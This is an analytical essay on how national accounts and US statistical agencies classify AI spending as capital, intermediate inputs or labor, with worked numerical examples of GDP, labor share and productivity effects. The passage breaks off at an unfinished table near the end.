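# Should statistical agencies count AI systems as capital, intermediate inputs or labor?

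## How the accounts tell capital, intermediate inputs and labor apart

National accounts are the official statistics of a country's output, income, spending and wealth. They include gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year or a quarter. Statistical offices follow a common rulebook, the System of National Accounts (SNA), so that readers can compare countries. The latest version, the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), keeps the basic theoretical framework of the 2008 version and adds guidance on newer matters such as digitalization.

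Statisticians describe production by sorting what a business pays for into a few classes. Labor is the work of people. Capital is the buildings, equipment, software and other things that a business uses for more than a year. Intermediate inputs are goods and services that it buys from other producers and uses up within the accounting period, such as electricity or legal advice.

Artificial intelligence (AI) has some features of capital, intermediate inputs and labor. A trained model can serve its developer for a long time, as a machine does. Many customers never own a model but use one over a network and pay by use or by subscription, much as they pay for electricity. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, may do work that a firm used to pay people to do. The US accounts have no line item for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026), economists at the Bureau of Economic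 Analysis (BEA), which compiles those accounts, note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. AI is therefore counted within broader categories, and the choice of category affects measured productivity, the split of income between workers and owners, and sometimes GDP. Tax codes draw similar distinctions, which have financial consequences.

### Value added and GDP

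Value added is a producer's output minus the intermediate inputs it used. A bakery that sells bread for 100 and uses flour and power worth 40 has value added of 60. The 40 is already part of the miller's and the power company's output, so subtracting it avoids counting it twice in the national total. GDP is the sum of all producers' value added, plus taxes on products (less subsidies).

Statisticians can reach the same total by three routes. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, also written at the BEA, give the formulas, which in slightly simplified form are:

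- By production: GDP = gross output − intermediate inputs, summed over producers
- By expenditure: GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports
- By income: GDP = compensation of employees + taxes on production and imports (less subsidies) + net operating surplus + depreciation

The routes agree because every dollar that a final buyer spends on domestic output ends up as somebody's income. Compensation of employees, which the 2025 SNA renames remuneration of employees, covers pay in cash and in kind. Operating surplus is what remains of a producer's value added after it pays employees and taxes on production, but before it pays interest. The labor share is the part of value added that people receive for their work. It is hard to measure for the self-employed, whose earnings national accountants call mixed income, because nobody can observe how much of a plumber's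 earnings is pay for the plumber's time and how much is a return on the van.

Depreciation is the fall in the value of a producer's assets during the period through wear, normal obsolescence and normal accidental damage. It is a cost of production, so in principle value added should exclude it. Statisticians still publish gross figures, partly out of habit and partly because depreciation is hard to measure. The 2025 revision shifts the emphasis somewhat toward net figures. The United Nations' *Report of the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts* (2023) recommended growth in net domestic product as the conceptually preferred measure of economic growth, for use alongside GDP growth. The gap between gross and net figures can be wide for assets as short-lived as AI models.

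### Where the lines run

Production transforms some intermediate inputs, as when grain becomes flour, and uses up others. The draft text in *System of National Accounts 2025 full chapters* (2024), from the National Statistician's Committee for Advice on Standards for Economic Statistics, a British advisory body, puts electricity and most services in the second group.

A fixed asset is a product that a producer uses repeatedly or continuously for more than one year. Physical durability does not determine whether a product qualifies. The United Nations' *Capital account*, a draft chapter of the same rulebook, gives the example of coal, which may keep indefinitely but is not a fixed asset because it can be burned only once. Software can be a fixed asset even though it has no physical form. When a business buys a fixed asset, statisticians record the purchase as investment and do not subtract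 the price from the business's value added. They do the same when a firm makes a fixed asset for its own use, which is called own-account investment. Because there is no sale, they usually value the asset at what it cost to make.

Statisticians draw the line between capital and intermediate inputs partly by convention. Saws and hammers last for years, but statisticians may count them as intermediate inputs if the purchases are regular and very small compared with spending on machinery. Countries where such tools make up a large part of producers' equipment may count them as fixed assets instead. Routine repairs are an intermediate input, while a major renovation that extends a building's life is investment.

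The accounts assign an asset to its economic owner, the party that bears the risks and takes the rewards of using it, even if another party holds legal title. This rule determines how statisticians record leases. Under an operating lease, the lessor remains responsible for the condition of the machine, and the user's rental payments buy a service, which is an intermediate input. Under a financial lease, the user takes on the risks and rewards, so statisticians record the user as buying the machine with a loan from the lessor, and they split the later payments into interest and repayment. The user's value added is lower under an operating lease even when the machine is the same, and a firm may choose that lease for tax or financing reasons unrelated to technology. The United Nations' *Earned income accounts* adds that, across the whole economy, the lessors' surpluses tend to offset what the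 users' accounts lose.

An owner bears a cost for using a machine too, though no invoice shows it. Economists call the flow of use an asset provides in a period its capital services, and value it at its user cost, which is the return the owner requires plus depreciation, adjusted for any change in the asset's price. In an example from the draft SNA, an asset will add 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to production over five years, with 5% interest and no inflation. Discounting those sums gives a value of 282 at the start of the first year and 191 at the start of the second. First-year depreciation is therefore 91, and the other 9 of that year's 100 in capital services is the return on the money tied up in the asset. If the firm owns the asset, both parts stay inside its value added. If it rents the asset on an operating lease, it pays for both through the rental, and they count in the lessor's value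 added instead.

In the national accounts, only persons supply labor. The United Nations' draft chapter *Labour* (2024) defines employees as persons who work for a resident producer by agreement and receive remuneration for it. It defines labor input as all the persons, employees and self-employed, who take part in production.

Even so, a person's work does not always enter a firm's accounts as labor. A worker hired through a temporary employment agency is the agency's employee and counts in the agency's industry. The firm where the person works records only the agency's fee, as an intermediate input. The SNA says that, for productivity purposes, statisticians would ideally count the hours and output in the industry where the person works, but that they probably cannot collect the data. It confines any such reallocation to a supplementary table.

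Statisticians also have to separate labor costs from intermediate inputs in what employers provide to their staff. They count a uniform as an intermediate input and ordinary housing as pay in kind. The classification doesn't affect the employer's profit, since both are costs, but it does affect GDP. If statisticians move an item from intermediate inputs to pay in kind, it becomes income and consumption of the employee's household, and the employer's value added rises by the same amount.

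Statisticians have also changed which spending counts as investment. In 1999 the BEA began to count business spending on software as investment, and in 2013 it did the same for research and development. Highfill and Samuels list the software change among the improvements in data that helped economists find the contribution of computers to US growth. Both changes raised GDP, even though firms bought and built the same things as before, because the accounts had previously treated this spending as a current cost.

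### One purchase, recorded three ways

A hypothetical firm sells services worth 100 a year to households. It employs ten people at 7 each and buys nothing from other firms, so its value added is 100, of which 70 goes to employees and 30 is surplus. The firm then replaces six employees with AI, for which it pays a provider 30 a year. Sales stay at 100, total wages fall to 28, and the surplus rises to 42.

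The provider spends 20 a year on wages for people who build models. Statisticians capitalize the 20, recording it as own-account investment, and each year the existing models lose 20 in value as newer ones replace them. For simplicity, the provider uses no chips or power, nothing else in the example depreciates, there are no taxes, and prices do not change.

| | Before AI | AI as intermediate input | AI as capital | AI as labor |
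|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's value added | 100 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Workers counted | 10 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Value added per worker | 10 | 17.5 | 25 | 10 |
| Rise in labor productivity | | 75% | 150% | none |
| Firm's labor share | 70% | 40% | 28% | 58% |
| GDP, provider at home | 100 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| GDP, provider abroad | 100 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Net national income, provider abroad | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

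If AI is an intermediate input, the 30 is subtracted from the firm's output like an electricity bill, leaving value added of 70. That is 17.5 for each of the four people, and their wages of 28 are 40% of value added. Highfill and colleagues record a three-month license for an AI code generator this way in one of their small examples.

The models count as capital if the firm is treated as their economic owner, as it would be under a financial lease. The firm then buys no service, so value added stays at 100. The 30 becomes the user cost of an asset, made up of 20 of depreciation and 10 of return. Both are part of the firm's gross surplus of 72, and the firm pays them to the provider as repayment and interest, which leaves it with the same 42. Measured value added per person is 25, and the four people receive 28% of the total.

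To record AI as labor, statisticians would have to drop the rule that only people supply labor. They would count six AI workers alongside the four people and record the 30 spent on AI as pay. Ten workers would still produce 100, so measured productivity would not change. The labor share would fall from 70% to 58% only because an AI worker costs 5 where a person cost 7. But 30 of that 58 would go to the provider that owns the AI, leaving 28 for employees, so the labor share would be a misleading guide to how employees are doing.

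None of these is the one true productivity figure. Output per worker depends on everything else the worker uses, including equipment and purchased services, which is why a draft from the National Statistician's Committee for Advice on Standards for Economic Statistics calls it "a somewhat unsophisticated measure". Agency workers would have the same effect as AI here. If the firm had replaced its six employees with six agency workers for the same fee of 30, its accounts would also show 17.5 per worker and a labor share of 40%.

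GDP is 120 in each version, because the classification only moves value added between the firm and the provider. If AI is an intermediate input, the provider's output is 50, made up of 30 in services sold and 20 in models built for its own use. It buys no inputs, so its value added is also 50, and adding the firm's 70 gives 120. If AI is capital or labor, the provider's only output is the 20 of new models, and the firm accounts for the other 100. Measured by expenditure, GDP is also 120, with 100 of household consumption and 20 of investment.

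Unlike the firm's labor share, the national labor share is the same whether AI is counted as an intermediate input or as capital, at least if the provider is domestic. Employees of the firm and the provider together earn 48, or 40% of GDP, in both cases, because the choice only moves value added between industries. Counting AI as labor raises the national share to 65%.

The capital version assumes that statisticians record the models as investment at their cost of 20. If the provider sold them to the firm at a markup, statisticians would record the higher price instead, and GDP would exceed 120. Depreciation would rise by the same amount, so net domestic product would not change.

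This raises the question of whether GDP should have risen from 100 to 120. Households receive services worth 100 before and after. The additional 20 is investment in models, and all of it replaces models that have lost their value, so net domestic product stays at 100. If the stock of models were growing, part of the investment would add to wealth, and net domestic product would rise too.

Now suppose that statisticians did not capitalize model building, and treated it as they treated software before 1999. If AI is an intermediate input, the provider's output is just the 30 it sells. Its value added is also 30, made up of 20 in wages and 10 in surplus, so GDP is 70 plus 30, or 100. For a domestic provider, then, the level of GDP depends on how statisticians treat model building and is unaffected by how they classify the customer's payment.

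This is no longer true when the provider is in another country, because its value added then belongs to that country's GDP. If the firm imports an AI service, GDP is household consumption of 100 minus imports of 30, or 70. If the firm is instead the economic owner of the models, it imports an asset worth 20 each year, which adds 20 to both investment and imports and leaves GDP at 100.

GDP is also 100 if the AI workers count as labor, because of a rule that the SNA already applies to people. Non-residents who work for a resident employer are part of the country's labor input, and the United Nations chapter on labor extends this to non-resident border workers who work from home. Their pay is income that flows abroad rather than an import, so it does not reduce GDP.

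National income takes account of those flows. Gross national income is GDP plus the income that residents receive from abroad, minus the income that they pay to non-residents. Net national income also deducts depreciation. For the imported service, nothing more is deducted, so net national income equals GDP at 70. For the asset, the country subtracts 20 of depreciation and 10 of interest paid to the foreign provider from its GDP of 100, which leaves 70. For the foreign AI workers, it subtracts their pay of 30, which also leaves 70. The country pays the provider 30 a year in each case, and the classification only determines at which stage of the accounts the 30 is deducted. The United Nations chapter on earned incomes describes GDP as a measure of production and national income as a measure of income. For a country that buys its AI from abroad, net national income is probably the safer figure,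 because GDP would either fall by 30% or stay the same depending on how the AI is classified.

### The same purchase in growth accounting

Output per worker takes no separate account of machines or purchased services. Growth accounting does, by splitting the growth of output into the contributions of each input and a remainder, total factor productivity (TFP):

growth of output = (s_L × growth of labor) + (s_K × growth of capital services) + (s_M × growth of intermediate inputs) + growth of TFP

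Each weight *s* is an input's share of total cost, and the weights add up to one. Statisticians assume that firms buy each input up to the point where the last unit just earns back its cost. On that assumption, 1% more of an input raises output by 1% times the input's share of cost. The growth rates refer to quantities, so statisticians first divide spending by a price index, called a deflator. TFP reflects economies of scale, changes in how fully firms use their capacity, and measurement errors, as well as the technical progress it is often taken to measure.

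In the firm with four people and an AI, AI accounts for 30% of costs, wages for 28%, and other capital for 42% if we treat the surplus as the cost of that capital. If the firm uses 10% more AI the next year and its output rises by 4%, with nothing else changing, AI contributes 0.30 × 10%, or 3 percentage points, of the growth, and TFP grows by the remaining 1%. TFP growth is the same whether AI is classed as capital, an intermediate input or labor, because reclassifying AI only moves its weight and its growth from one term of the equation to another.

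The calculation assumes the same 10% growth in the quantity of AI each time, but in practice statisticians would measure that quantity differently for each category. For an intermediate input, they would deflate the firm's payments with a price index for services. For capital, they would build up a stock from past investment and derive its capital services. For labor, they would need something like hours or numbers of workers. I see no reason in the accounts themselves why these methods should give the same growth rate.

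The classification also matters when TFP is calculated from value added, with only labor and capital as inputs. If AI is an intermediate input, its contribution of 3 points is first subtracted from output growth. Value added is 70% of output, so the remaining 1 point amounts to value-added growth of about 1.4%. All of this counts as TFP growth, because neither the four people nor the other capital has grown. If AI is capital or labor, value added equals output and grows by 4%. AI accounts for 3 points of that growth, so TFP grows by 1%. Labor productivity in the same year rises by about 1.4% if AI is an intermediate input and by 4% if it is capital. If AI is labor, labor productivity falls by about 2%, because the count of workers rises by 6%, from 10 to 10.6, while output rises by only 4%.

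All of these figures assume that statisticians measure the AI. But businesses may get it free or bundled with other products, and Highfill and Samuels point out that an unmeasured or mismeasured input ends up in TFP. If the firm's extra AI came in a software package it already bought, and the statistics showed no increase in the package, recorded TFP growth would be 4% instead of 1%.

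## How AI spending is recorded today

Statisticians record AI spending differently depending on whether a business builds its AI, licenses it, pays for it by use or receives it as a feature of another product. They also work from two editions of the System of National Accounts (SNA). The United States still follows the 2008 SNA, which, unlike the 2025 SNA, does not mention AI. In a resolution of June 10, 2025, the UN Economic and Social Council (2025) asked member states to support implementation of the 2025 edition. *Toward Economics Statistics On*, a BEA working paper (Santiago Calderón 2026), gives 2029–2030 as the target window for implementation. For the rest of the decade, two countries may well record the same spending in different ways.

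### What the 2025 SNA prescribes

The 2025 edition has a new chapter on digitalization. The United Nations' draft text, *Chapter 22*, defines AI as the capability of a computer program, or of a system that a program controls, to recognize, reason, communicate and predict in ways that emulate humans. The draft's examples include machine translation, fraud detection, face recognition and lenders' risk assessments, so an official AI total could include systems that banks have run for many years.

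Under the draft, AI systems belong to an asset class named "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems". The United Nations encourages countries to show AI as an "of which" item, a separate line for the part of the total that is AI. If a country invests 500 in software, including 80 in AI, the total stays at 500 and the new line shows 80. An AI system counts as software even when it includes data and hardware, because software controls it. But a machine with AI built into it, such as an autonomous tractor, still counts as equipment.

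These rules go back to the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' guidance note *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, which classed AI as intellectual property. Statistical offices commented on the proposal before July 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About a third of the 48 respondents, who came from 46 economies, thought that making AI more visible had little or no relevance (Advisory Expert Group on National Accounts, *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the National Accounts*, 2022).

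The timing may explain why the rules cover AI that a firm owns in much more detail than AI that it uses as a service. When the United Nations consulted countries on the draft chapter, one comment was that the AI section did not mention or explain AI services. The editors responded by adding the words "including artificial intelligence computing services" to a sentence about cloud computing, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*. Another comment questioned how a line for AI assets could inform the analysis of labor markets, one of the purposes given in the draft. The editors agreed to rewrite the passage, but the question still seems a good one, because a firm that replaces half its staff with an AI service owns no AI and would add nothing to the new line.

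### Training data

Statisticians value AI that a firm builds for itself at cost, and training data, the examples from which a model learns, can be a large part of that cost. A 2021 draft of the guidance note, which the UN Statistics Division published, proposed including training data, but the endorsed version leaves it out.

The reason is double counting. The 2025 SNA makes data a separate asset, so statisticians would count the same spending twice if they also included it in the value of the AI. Suppose a firm spends 30 on preparing a training set and 70 on everything else. If statisticians value the data at 30 and the AI at 70, they record investment of 100, which is what the firm spent, but if they value the AI at 100, they record 130.

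The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts acknowledged that the exclusion has its own drawback. A developer that sells AI will set a price that recovers the 30 spent on data, so a purchased system enters the accounts at a higher value than an identical one built in-house. The draft chapter then loosened the rule so that statisticians may include a database's cost in an AI program if the firm assembles the database solely as a step in making that program and cannot reuse it. Total investment is the same either way, provided that they count the data only once, but the "of which" line for AI would be 70 in a country that excludes the data and 100 in one that includes it.

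The IMF notes that under the 2008 SNA, statisticians recorded the cost of producing data as intermediate consumption. The new rules count data as an asset if it meets the usual test of being used in production for more than a year. Much commercial data goes out of date sooner than that. Statisticians should treat the cost of such data as intermediate consumption, but if they cannot separate it from the rest, under the United Nations draft they may capitalize all of the data and assume a short average life.

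Similar distinctions apply to data that an AI developer buys. A copy that the developer may use freely in production for more than a year is a fixed asset, while a non-exclusive right to use a copy for a limited or specific purpose is generally a service. If the developer uses the data only once, to make one product, statisticians may include the cost in the value of that product. Data that a finished system needs to run, such as the weather and positioning feeds of an autonomous tractor, is intermediate consumption by the system's user.

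Some AI programs also improve as people use them. Statisticians do not record this improvement as investment because they think its cost is probably small, but they may adjust the program's depreciation rate.

### Licenses and cloud contracts

Most businesses get their AI from someone else, so how statisticians record it depends on the contract. Guidance note DZ.7 repeats the 2008 SNA's rules for software licenses and applies them to AI, and the draft chapter adds rules for cloud computing. Together, these rules give the following steps.

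1. If a business has a license to use the software in production for more than a year, and takes on the risks and rewards of ownership, it has bought a fixed asset. A single payment for several years is a good indication of this. Regular payments under a multi-year contract can qualify too.
2. If the license runs for one year but renews automatically, statisticians treat it in the same way, for practical reasons.
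3. If the business makes a large first payment and smaller ones in later years, the first payment is investment and the later ones buy a service.
4. If the license is for less than a year, or the business makes regular payments without a long-term contract, all the payments buy a service. For a business, that is an intermediate input.
5. If the license allows the business to reproduce the software and take over the distribution, support and maintenance of the copies, it has bought all or part of the original.
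6. If the business has a long-term contract for a dedicated server in a provider's data center, and bears the operating risk, it is the server's economic owner under a financial lease. A business that draws on shared servers as needed is buying a service.

Pay-per-use AI falls under the fourth step, and the servers that run it fall under the last sentence of the sixth step. The provider meters each customer's use, runs many customers' work on the same machines, and bears the risk that the machines stand idle.

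Other contracts are harder to classify. If a business pays 100 a month for an AI tool and can cancel at any time, the payments count as intermediate input of 1,200 a year. If it instead pays 1,200 for an automatically renewing annual license to the same tool, the payment counts as investment and the business's value added is 1,200 higher. The United Nations draft also allows a long-term license to be an asset when the customer uses the software through the cloud, so it is unclear how to classify a three-year agreement for access to a model on the provider's servers. If the customer pays by use, receives no copy and gets whichever model the provider currently offers, it bears few of the risks of ownership, and the agreement seems closer to a service. A fixed fee for a named program over three years looks more like a license.

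Crowe, an accounting firm, says in its guide *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026) that multi-year AI platform agreements commonly cost $1 million or more a year, and that US company accounting has no standard specific to AI. Businesses often answer statistical surveys from their own books, so if two companies record the same contract differently, the difference will probably carry through the survey into the national accounts.

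### How US agencies treat AI

The BEA's investment figures already include both software that contains AI and the research and development (R&D) behind the algorithms. The BEA's practice is therefore closer to the 2025 SNA than Highfill and colleagues' January 2025 description suggests: "We do not view AI itself as an asset type". The figures do not show AI separately, so economists have to infer its contribution from broader investment and trade categories, as Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) points out.

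Highfill and colleagues work through three examples. In the first, a telecommunications company pays a software firm $100 for a customer service application that uses AI. In the second, the company develops the application in-house with its existing resources. In the third, a software firm pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and uses it to write custom software, which it sells for $100.

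| | AI software bought | AI software built in-house | AI used to write software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in software | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Investment in R&D | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Intermediate inputs | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| Compensation of employees | 60 | 0 | 75 |
| Gross operating surplus | 40 | 100 | 25 |
| GDP | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GDP is 100 in each case, but the accounting entries differ. The accounts record the purchased application entirely as software. When the company builds the same application itself, they record half of the value as R&D, because the company first had to develop the AI. The whole 100 also appears as operating surplus, because the accounts credit the company with a new asset and the example includes no additional pay.

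In the code generator example, $25 is the AI provider's value added and the remaining $75 is the software firm's. Highfill and colleagues warn against reading the $25 as the value of AI in the finished software. If the tool makes the firm's programmers more productive, the gain should appear in the firm's surplus, where nobody can separate it from the rest. If the same $25 bought a two-year license, the firm would have bought an asset, and GDP would be $125, with $100 from custom software and $25 from investment in the code generator.

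The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the official US productivity figures, does not measure AI separately either. According to its web page *Productivity and Super Intelligence* (last modified October 2026), BLS captures the use of AI implicitly, through its measure of software capital. "Super Intelligence" here means ordinary AI. A September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use the term but did not change the legal definition, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

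Software capital is likely to include AI that firms license for years or write themselves. Payments for AI that they rent probably fall within the BLS's measure of purchased services, along with legal advice and cleaning. An industry could therefore move much of its work to metered AI without any rise in its software capital.

### An imported chip

Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) follows an AI chip through the US accounts with made-up but plausible prices. Nvidia, which designs its chips in the United States, pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make one. It sells the chip for $40,000 to a foreign server maker, which puts it in a server and sells the server to a US data center owner for $50,000.

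For an imported Nvidia chip priced at $50,000, the accounts record $50,000 of investment in equipment and $50,000 of imports, which cancel out in GDP. The import entry is correct on its own, but $30,000 of the price is value that Nvidia added in the United States, and a matching export should bring it back into GDP. No export appears, because no chip was shipped out of the United States and no foreign buyer paid separately for the design. The $30,000 does appear as wages, profits and taxes when statisticians add up incomes.

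International guidelines, including the 2025 update, call for recording Nvidia's sale to the server maker as a US export. The BEA does not do this. It told Epoch AI that customs documents lack the information it would need, since the goods do not cross the US border. When the BEA considered the change in 2014, some also objected that counting foreign-made goods as exports would interfere with efforts to promote manufacturing at home. Taiwan follows the guidelines and leaves Nvidia's margin out of its own GDP, so the $30,000 is missing from the sum of all countries' GDP.

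A chip bought separately may not count as investment. The BEA records semiconductor purchases as intermediate inputs because manufacturers have historically put them into products for resale, according to a Goldman Sachs note quoted in Slashdot's *Goldman Sachs* (2025). That convention suits a carmaker, but chips that a data center owner buys to run for several years meet the SNA's definition of a fixed asset. Recording them as intermediate inputs understates GDP by their full price.

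### A data center

A data center's building counts as investment in structures, and its servers, cooling systems and network gear count as investment in equipment. The electricity that runs them is an intermediate input. If the operator rents the building, the usual lease rules determine who counts as its owner in the accounts.

Equipment is harder to record when a cloud company designs it and pays a contract manufacturer to build it, as several do with AI chips. The United Nations draft suggests valuing the design at cost but lets statisticians classify it as either equipment or R&D.

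Ownership also decides which country records the investment. If a French firm installs its own servers in rented space in a US data center, France records the investment, and the United States records an export of hosting services. The country where a data center is located may therefore not be the one that counts its servers as investment.

### A training run

In a training run, a developer uses thousands of chips to process data for weeks or months to produce a model. If the developer will use the model for more than a year, the 2025 SNA gives fairly clear grounds for capitalizing the cost, which would be recorded as software, in the "of which" item for AI. Highfill and colleagues would classify the development of the underlying AI as R&D and the application built on it as software. They do not discuss large training runs, which have features of both. The OECD notes that AI investment has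 no standard definition as an asset category and is closely related to computer equipment, software and databases, and R&D.

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) propose calling what training produces "model capital" and suggest that agencies may eventually need a separate asset category for it within intellectual property. They see this as an extension of the 2008 decision to capitalize R&D. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of an AI developer.

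The choice between software and R&D might seem to be only a matter of labels, since both count as investment. But the BEA estimates the two from different sources. For R&D it relies mainly on National Science Foundation surveys, in which businesses report their spending. These surveys have identified AI-related R&D separately since 2019. For software that firms write for their own use, it adds up costs, starting with labor. Santiago Calderón sets out the steps for data and databases, which the BEA plans to value by the same general approach:

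cost of the asset = employees × average wage × share of time spent on the asset × adjustment for other costs

Statisticians apply the formula to each occupation in each industry and add up the results. For data, the time shares come mostly from the skills listed in job advertisements. The adjustment is the ratio of output to pay in two computer service industries. To avoid counting the same work twice, the BEA deducts time already counted toward other assets. If workers in an occupation spend 40% of their time producing data, but 20% of them work mainly in R&D, the share falls to 40% × 80%, or 32%.

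An AI developer's costs differ greatly from those of an ordinary computer service firm. For example, a training run might cost 20 in wages and 80 in computing, which the developer buys from a domestic cloud provider that has no intermediate inputs. If statisticians capitalize the full cost, the developer's output is 100 and its value added is 20. The cloud provider's value added is 80, so GDP is 100. If they instead multiply wages by an adjustment factor of 2, they record a model worth 40. The developer's value added is then −40, and GDP is 40. If they don't record the model at all, the developer's value added is −80 and GDP is zero.

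The Goldman Sachs note claims that the BEA mostly records cloud services used to train AI as intermediate inputs. This is not in itself an error. The computing is an intermediate input to the developer however the model is recorded, and the 80 is added back to GDP if the model's recorded value includes it. The main unsettled point is whether US statistics do include it. A survey of R&D spending would probably capture more of the computing than an estimate based on programmers' pay, provided that developers report it as R&D.

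Statisticians who wanted to count training runs as capital would have trouble identifying them, because the same chips can train a model one week and run a finished one for customers (inference) the next. Korinek and McKelvey found so little data on the split between training and inference that they assumed it was roughly equal, based on what they call anecdotal evidence. They estimate US spending on AI computing at about $219 billion in 2025, valued at what it would cost to rent the chips. An error of 10 percentage points in the split would move about $22 billion of that total between investment and current production. Their training half also includes experiments and the generation of artificial training data, which a narrower definition of a training run might leave out.

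How to record training data is also unsettled. The 2025 SNA normally classifies it as a data asset. In the BEA's experimental figures, data that a firm produces for a specific purpose such as R&D counts under R&D instead. An AI laboratory's training data could therefore be classified differently in the United States than in a country that follows the SNA exactly.

### A business's pay-per-use bill

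When a bank pays an AI provider by the token (a small chunk of text used to meter language model use), it is buying a service. Statistical agencies record the payment as an intermediate input, and also as an import if the provider is abroad. This principle is settled practice. Korinek and McKelvey observe that most AI production therefore nets out of GDP as an intermediate good.

If the bank's programmers use the AI to write software that the bank will keep, the bill is still an intermediate input. But the software is own-account investment, and its cost should include the bill. An estimate based on wages can understate that cost. Suppose the programmers' pay for this work is 100 and other costs are 100, so multiplying pay by 2 gives the correct value of 200. The bank then replaces half of the programmers with an AI service that costs 10. The software now costs 160 to produce, but the formula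 gives 2 × 50, or 100. Recorded investment has halved, although the bank has just as much new software as before.

The BEA can update the adjustment each year, which would correct part of the error if the computer service industries replaced programmers at the same rate as banks. If the rates differed, the estimate would still be off. Because AI now writes a growing share of software, this seems to me a more serious problem than the lack of an AI line in the accounts.

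### A household subscription

A household that pays $20 a month for a chatbot adds $240 a year to household consumption, and to GDP if a domestic company provides the service. If an employer buys the same subscription for an employee, it is an intermediate input, and GDP rises only if the employer produces more as a result. The household's subscription can count as investment only if a member of the household uses it for a business, however long the subscription runs.

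A free chatbot adds nothing to household consumption, because nobody pays for it. The United Nations draft describes an optional extended account for the free services of digital platforms. That account might cover free chatbots, but it would not change GDP.

### An AI feature in office software

When a software company adds an AI assistant to a package of office programs, statisticians still record the package according to its license terms. Guidance note DZ.7 treats machines with built-in AI similarly, on the ground that separating the AI from the machine is neither possible nor practical.

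That leaves open how much of the package belongs in the new "of which" line. If the monthly price rises from 30 to 35 when the assistant is added, a statistician could count all 35 as AI, because the package now meets the definition, or only the additional 5. If the company adds the assistant at no charge, the statistician has no price difference to use.

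## The case for capital

The 2025 SNA already counts AI systems that firms build and own as capital. Some economists extend the argument to AI that firms rent, which the accounts record as an intermediate input. They argue that a machine contributes to production in the business that uses it, whoever owns it.

### Why an AI system counts as an asset

In guidance note DZ.7, the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts argued for treating AI as an asset. It placed AI among intellectual property products, a group of fixed assets that also includes research and development, mineral exploration and film originals. The 2008 SNA defines these products as the result of research, development, investigation or innovation that leads to knowledge. Their developers must be able to sell the knowledge or use it in production because legal or other protection restricts its use.

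AI meets most of this definition. People produce it through research and development, and a developer that controls access to a model can repeatedly sell that access or use the model in its own business. The difficulty was the word "knowledge", because an AI system performs a task itself rather than helping somebody perform it, as a blueprint does. The Working Group therefore proposed extending the definition to cover the creation of AI systems. Strassner (2024), in *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, gives the endorsed wording, which refers to "intelligent systems".

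The new wording added nothing to the accounts, since the existing software class already covered AI, as the Working Group acknowledged. The distinction behind the wording is also less clear than it looks, because a payroll program performs tasks too. But under the wider definition, a system can clearly take over a person's work and still be a fixed asset, like an industrial robot. The condition about protection fits open-weight models less well, because developers publish them for anyone to download, although a firm may use such a model in its own production for years.

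### Four kinds of AI spending

*Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), treats AI as a combination of software, data and computing power. An earlier paper by the same four economists, *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (2025), describes how these fit together by contrasting two ways of making software. For Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, programmers typed in the rules of chess and the moves that grandmasters recommended. In machine learning, the computer derives the rules and the good moves from training data, and the resulting model becomes the core of a piece of software. Data and computing have replaced much of the programmers' work, so a measure of AI capital that left them out would miss a large part of what went into the model.

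Each component already has a place in the accounts, as software or R&D, as data, or as equipment. This view of AI therefore needs no new class of asset. It does require statisticians to separate four kinds of spending, which a single firm often undertakes together. For an insurer, they might look like this:

| What the insurer pays for | How the accounts record it | What the capital case asks for |
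|---|---|---|
| Its own staff build a fraud-detection model for use over several years | Investment | Better measurement, especially of data |
| An AI service reads this month's claims | Intermediate input | An estimate of the capital behind the service |
| Rented computing adapts a model that the insurer will keep | Intermediate input, whose cost should also enter the value of the new model | Fuller capture of that cost |
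| Managers redesign claims handling and retrain staff | Current costs, mostly wages | Recognition as investment |

The rented computing in the third row needs no change in the rules, because the SNA already values an asset that a firm makes for itself at its full cost. But one subscription can pay for both reading claims and adapting a model, and the invoice may not show the split. If 30 of a bill of 100 goes toward the new model, that 30 counts as the insurer's own investment, and only the other 70 pays for capital that somebody else owns.

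Estimates of how much businesses and households spend on AI from outside providers vary widely. Bontadini and colleagues put global revenue from AI software and services at about $72 billion in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey estimate $164 billion for the United States alone. They infer revenue from the computing that AI uses, so their figure also includes a value for free chatbots.

### The capital behind a subscription

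When the insurer pays for an AI service, the money covers the use of models and chips that the provider owns. Bontadini and colleagues treat the fee as rent on this equipment and call the part that the customer in effect uses a shadow capital stock:

fee = user cost per unit of AI capital × shadow capital stock

As a formula, the user cost described earlier is:

user cost = price of a new unit × (required return + depreciation + expected fall in price)

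The fall in price, measured relative to the prices of what the customer sells, is a cost because an owner who buys today could have paid less by waiting a year. This term has a minus sign in the draft, but the draft's definitions imply a plus. If the depreciation rate already includes the loss from newer and cheaper models, statisticians would count that loss twice by also including it in the fall in price.

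If providers require a return of 20% a year, models lose 40% of their value each year and the price of new models is steady, the user cost of holding $1 of AI capital is $0.60 a year. An annual fee of $30 then implies a shadow stock of $50. If models lose 80% of their value each year, the user cost rises to $1.00 and the same fee implies a stock of $30. Estimating the stock from the fee therefore requires an assumption about how long models last.

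The income that AI capital earns is easier to correct, because statisticians need to know only the fee for AI services. Suppose insurers pay 100 in wages, earn 10 from AI they own and pay 30 for AI services. The providers pay 40 in wages and earn 50 from their AI, including the 30 from insurers.

| | Insurers, as recorded | Insurers, corrected | Providers, as recorded | Providers, corrected | Both together |
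|---|---|---|---|---|---|
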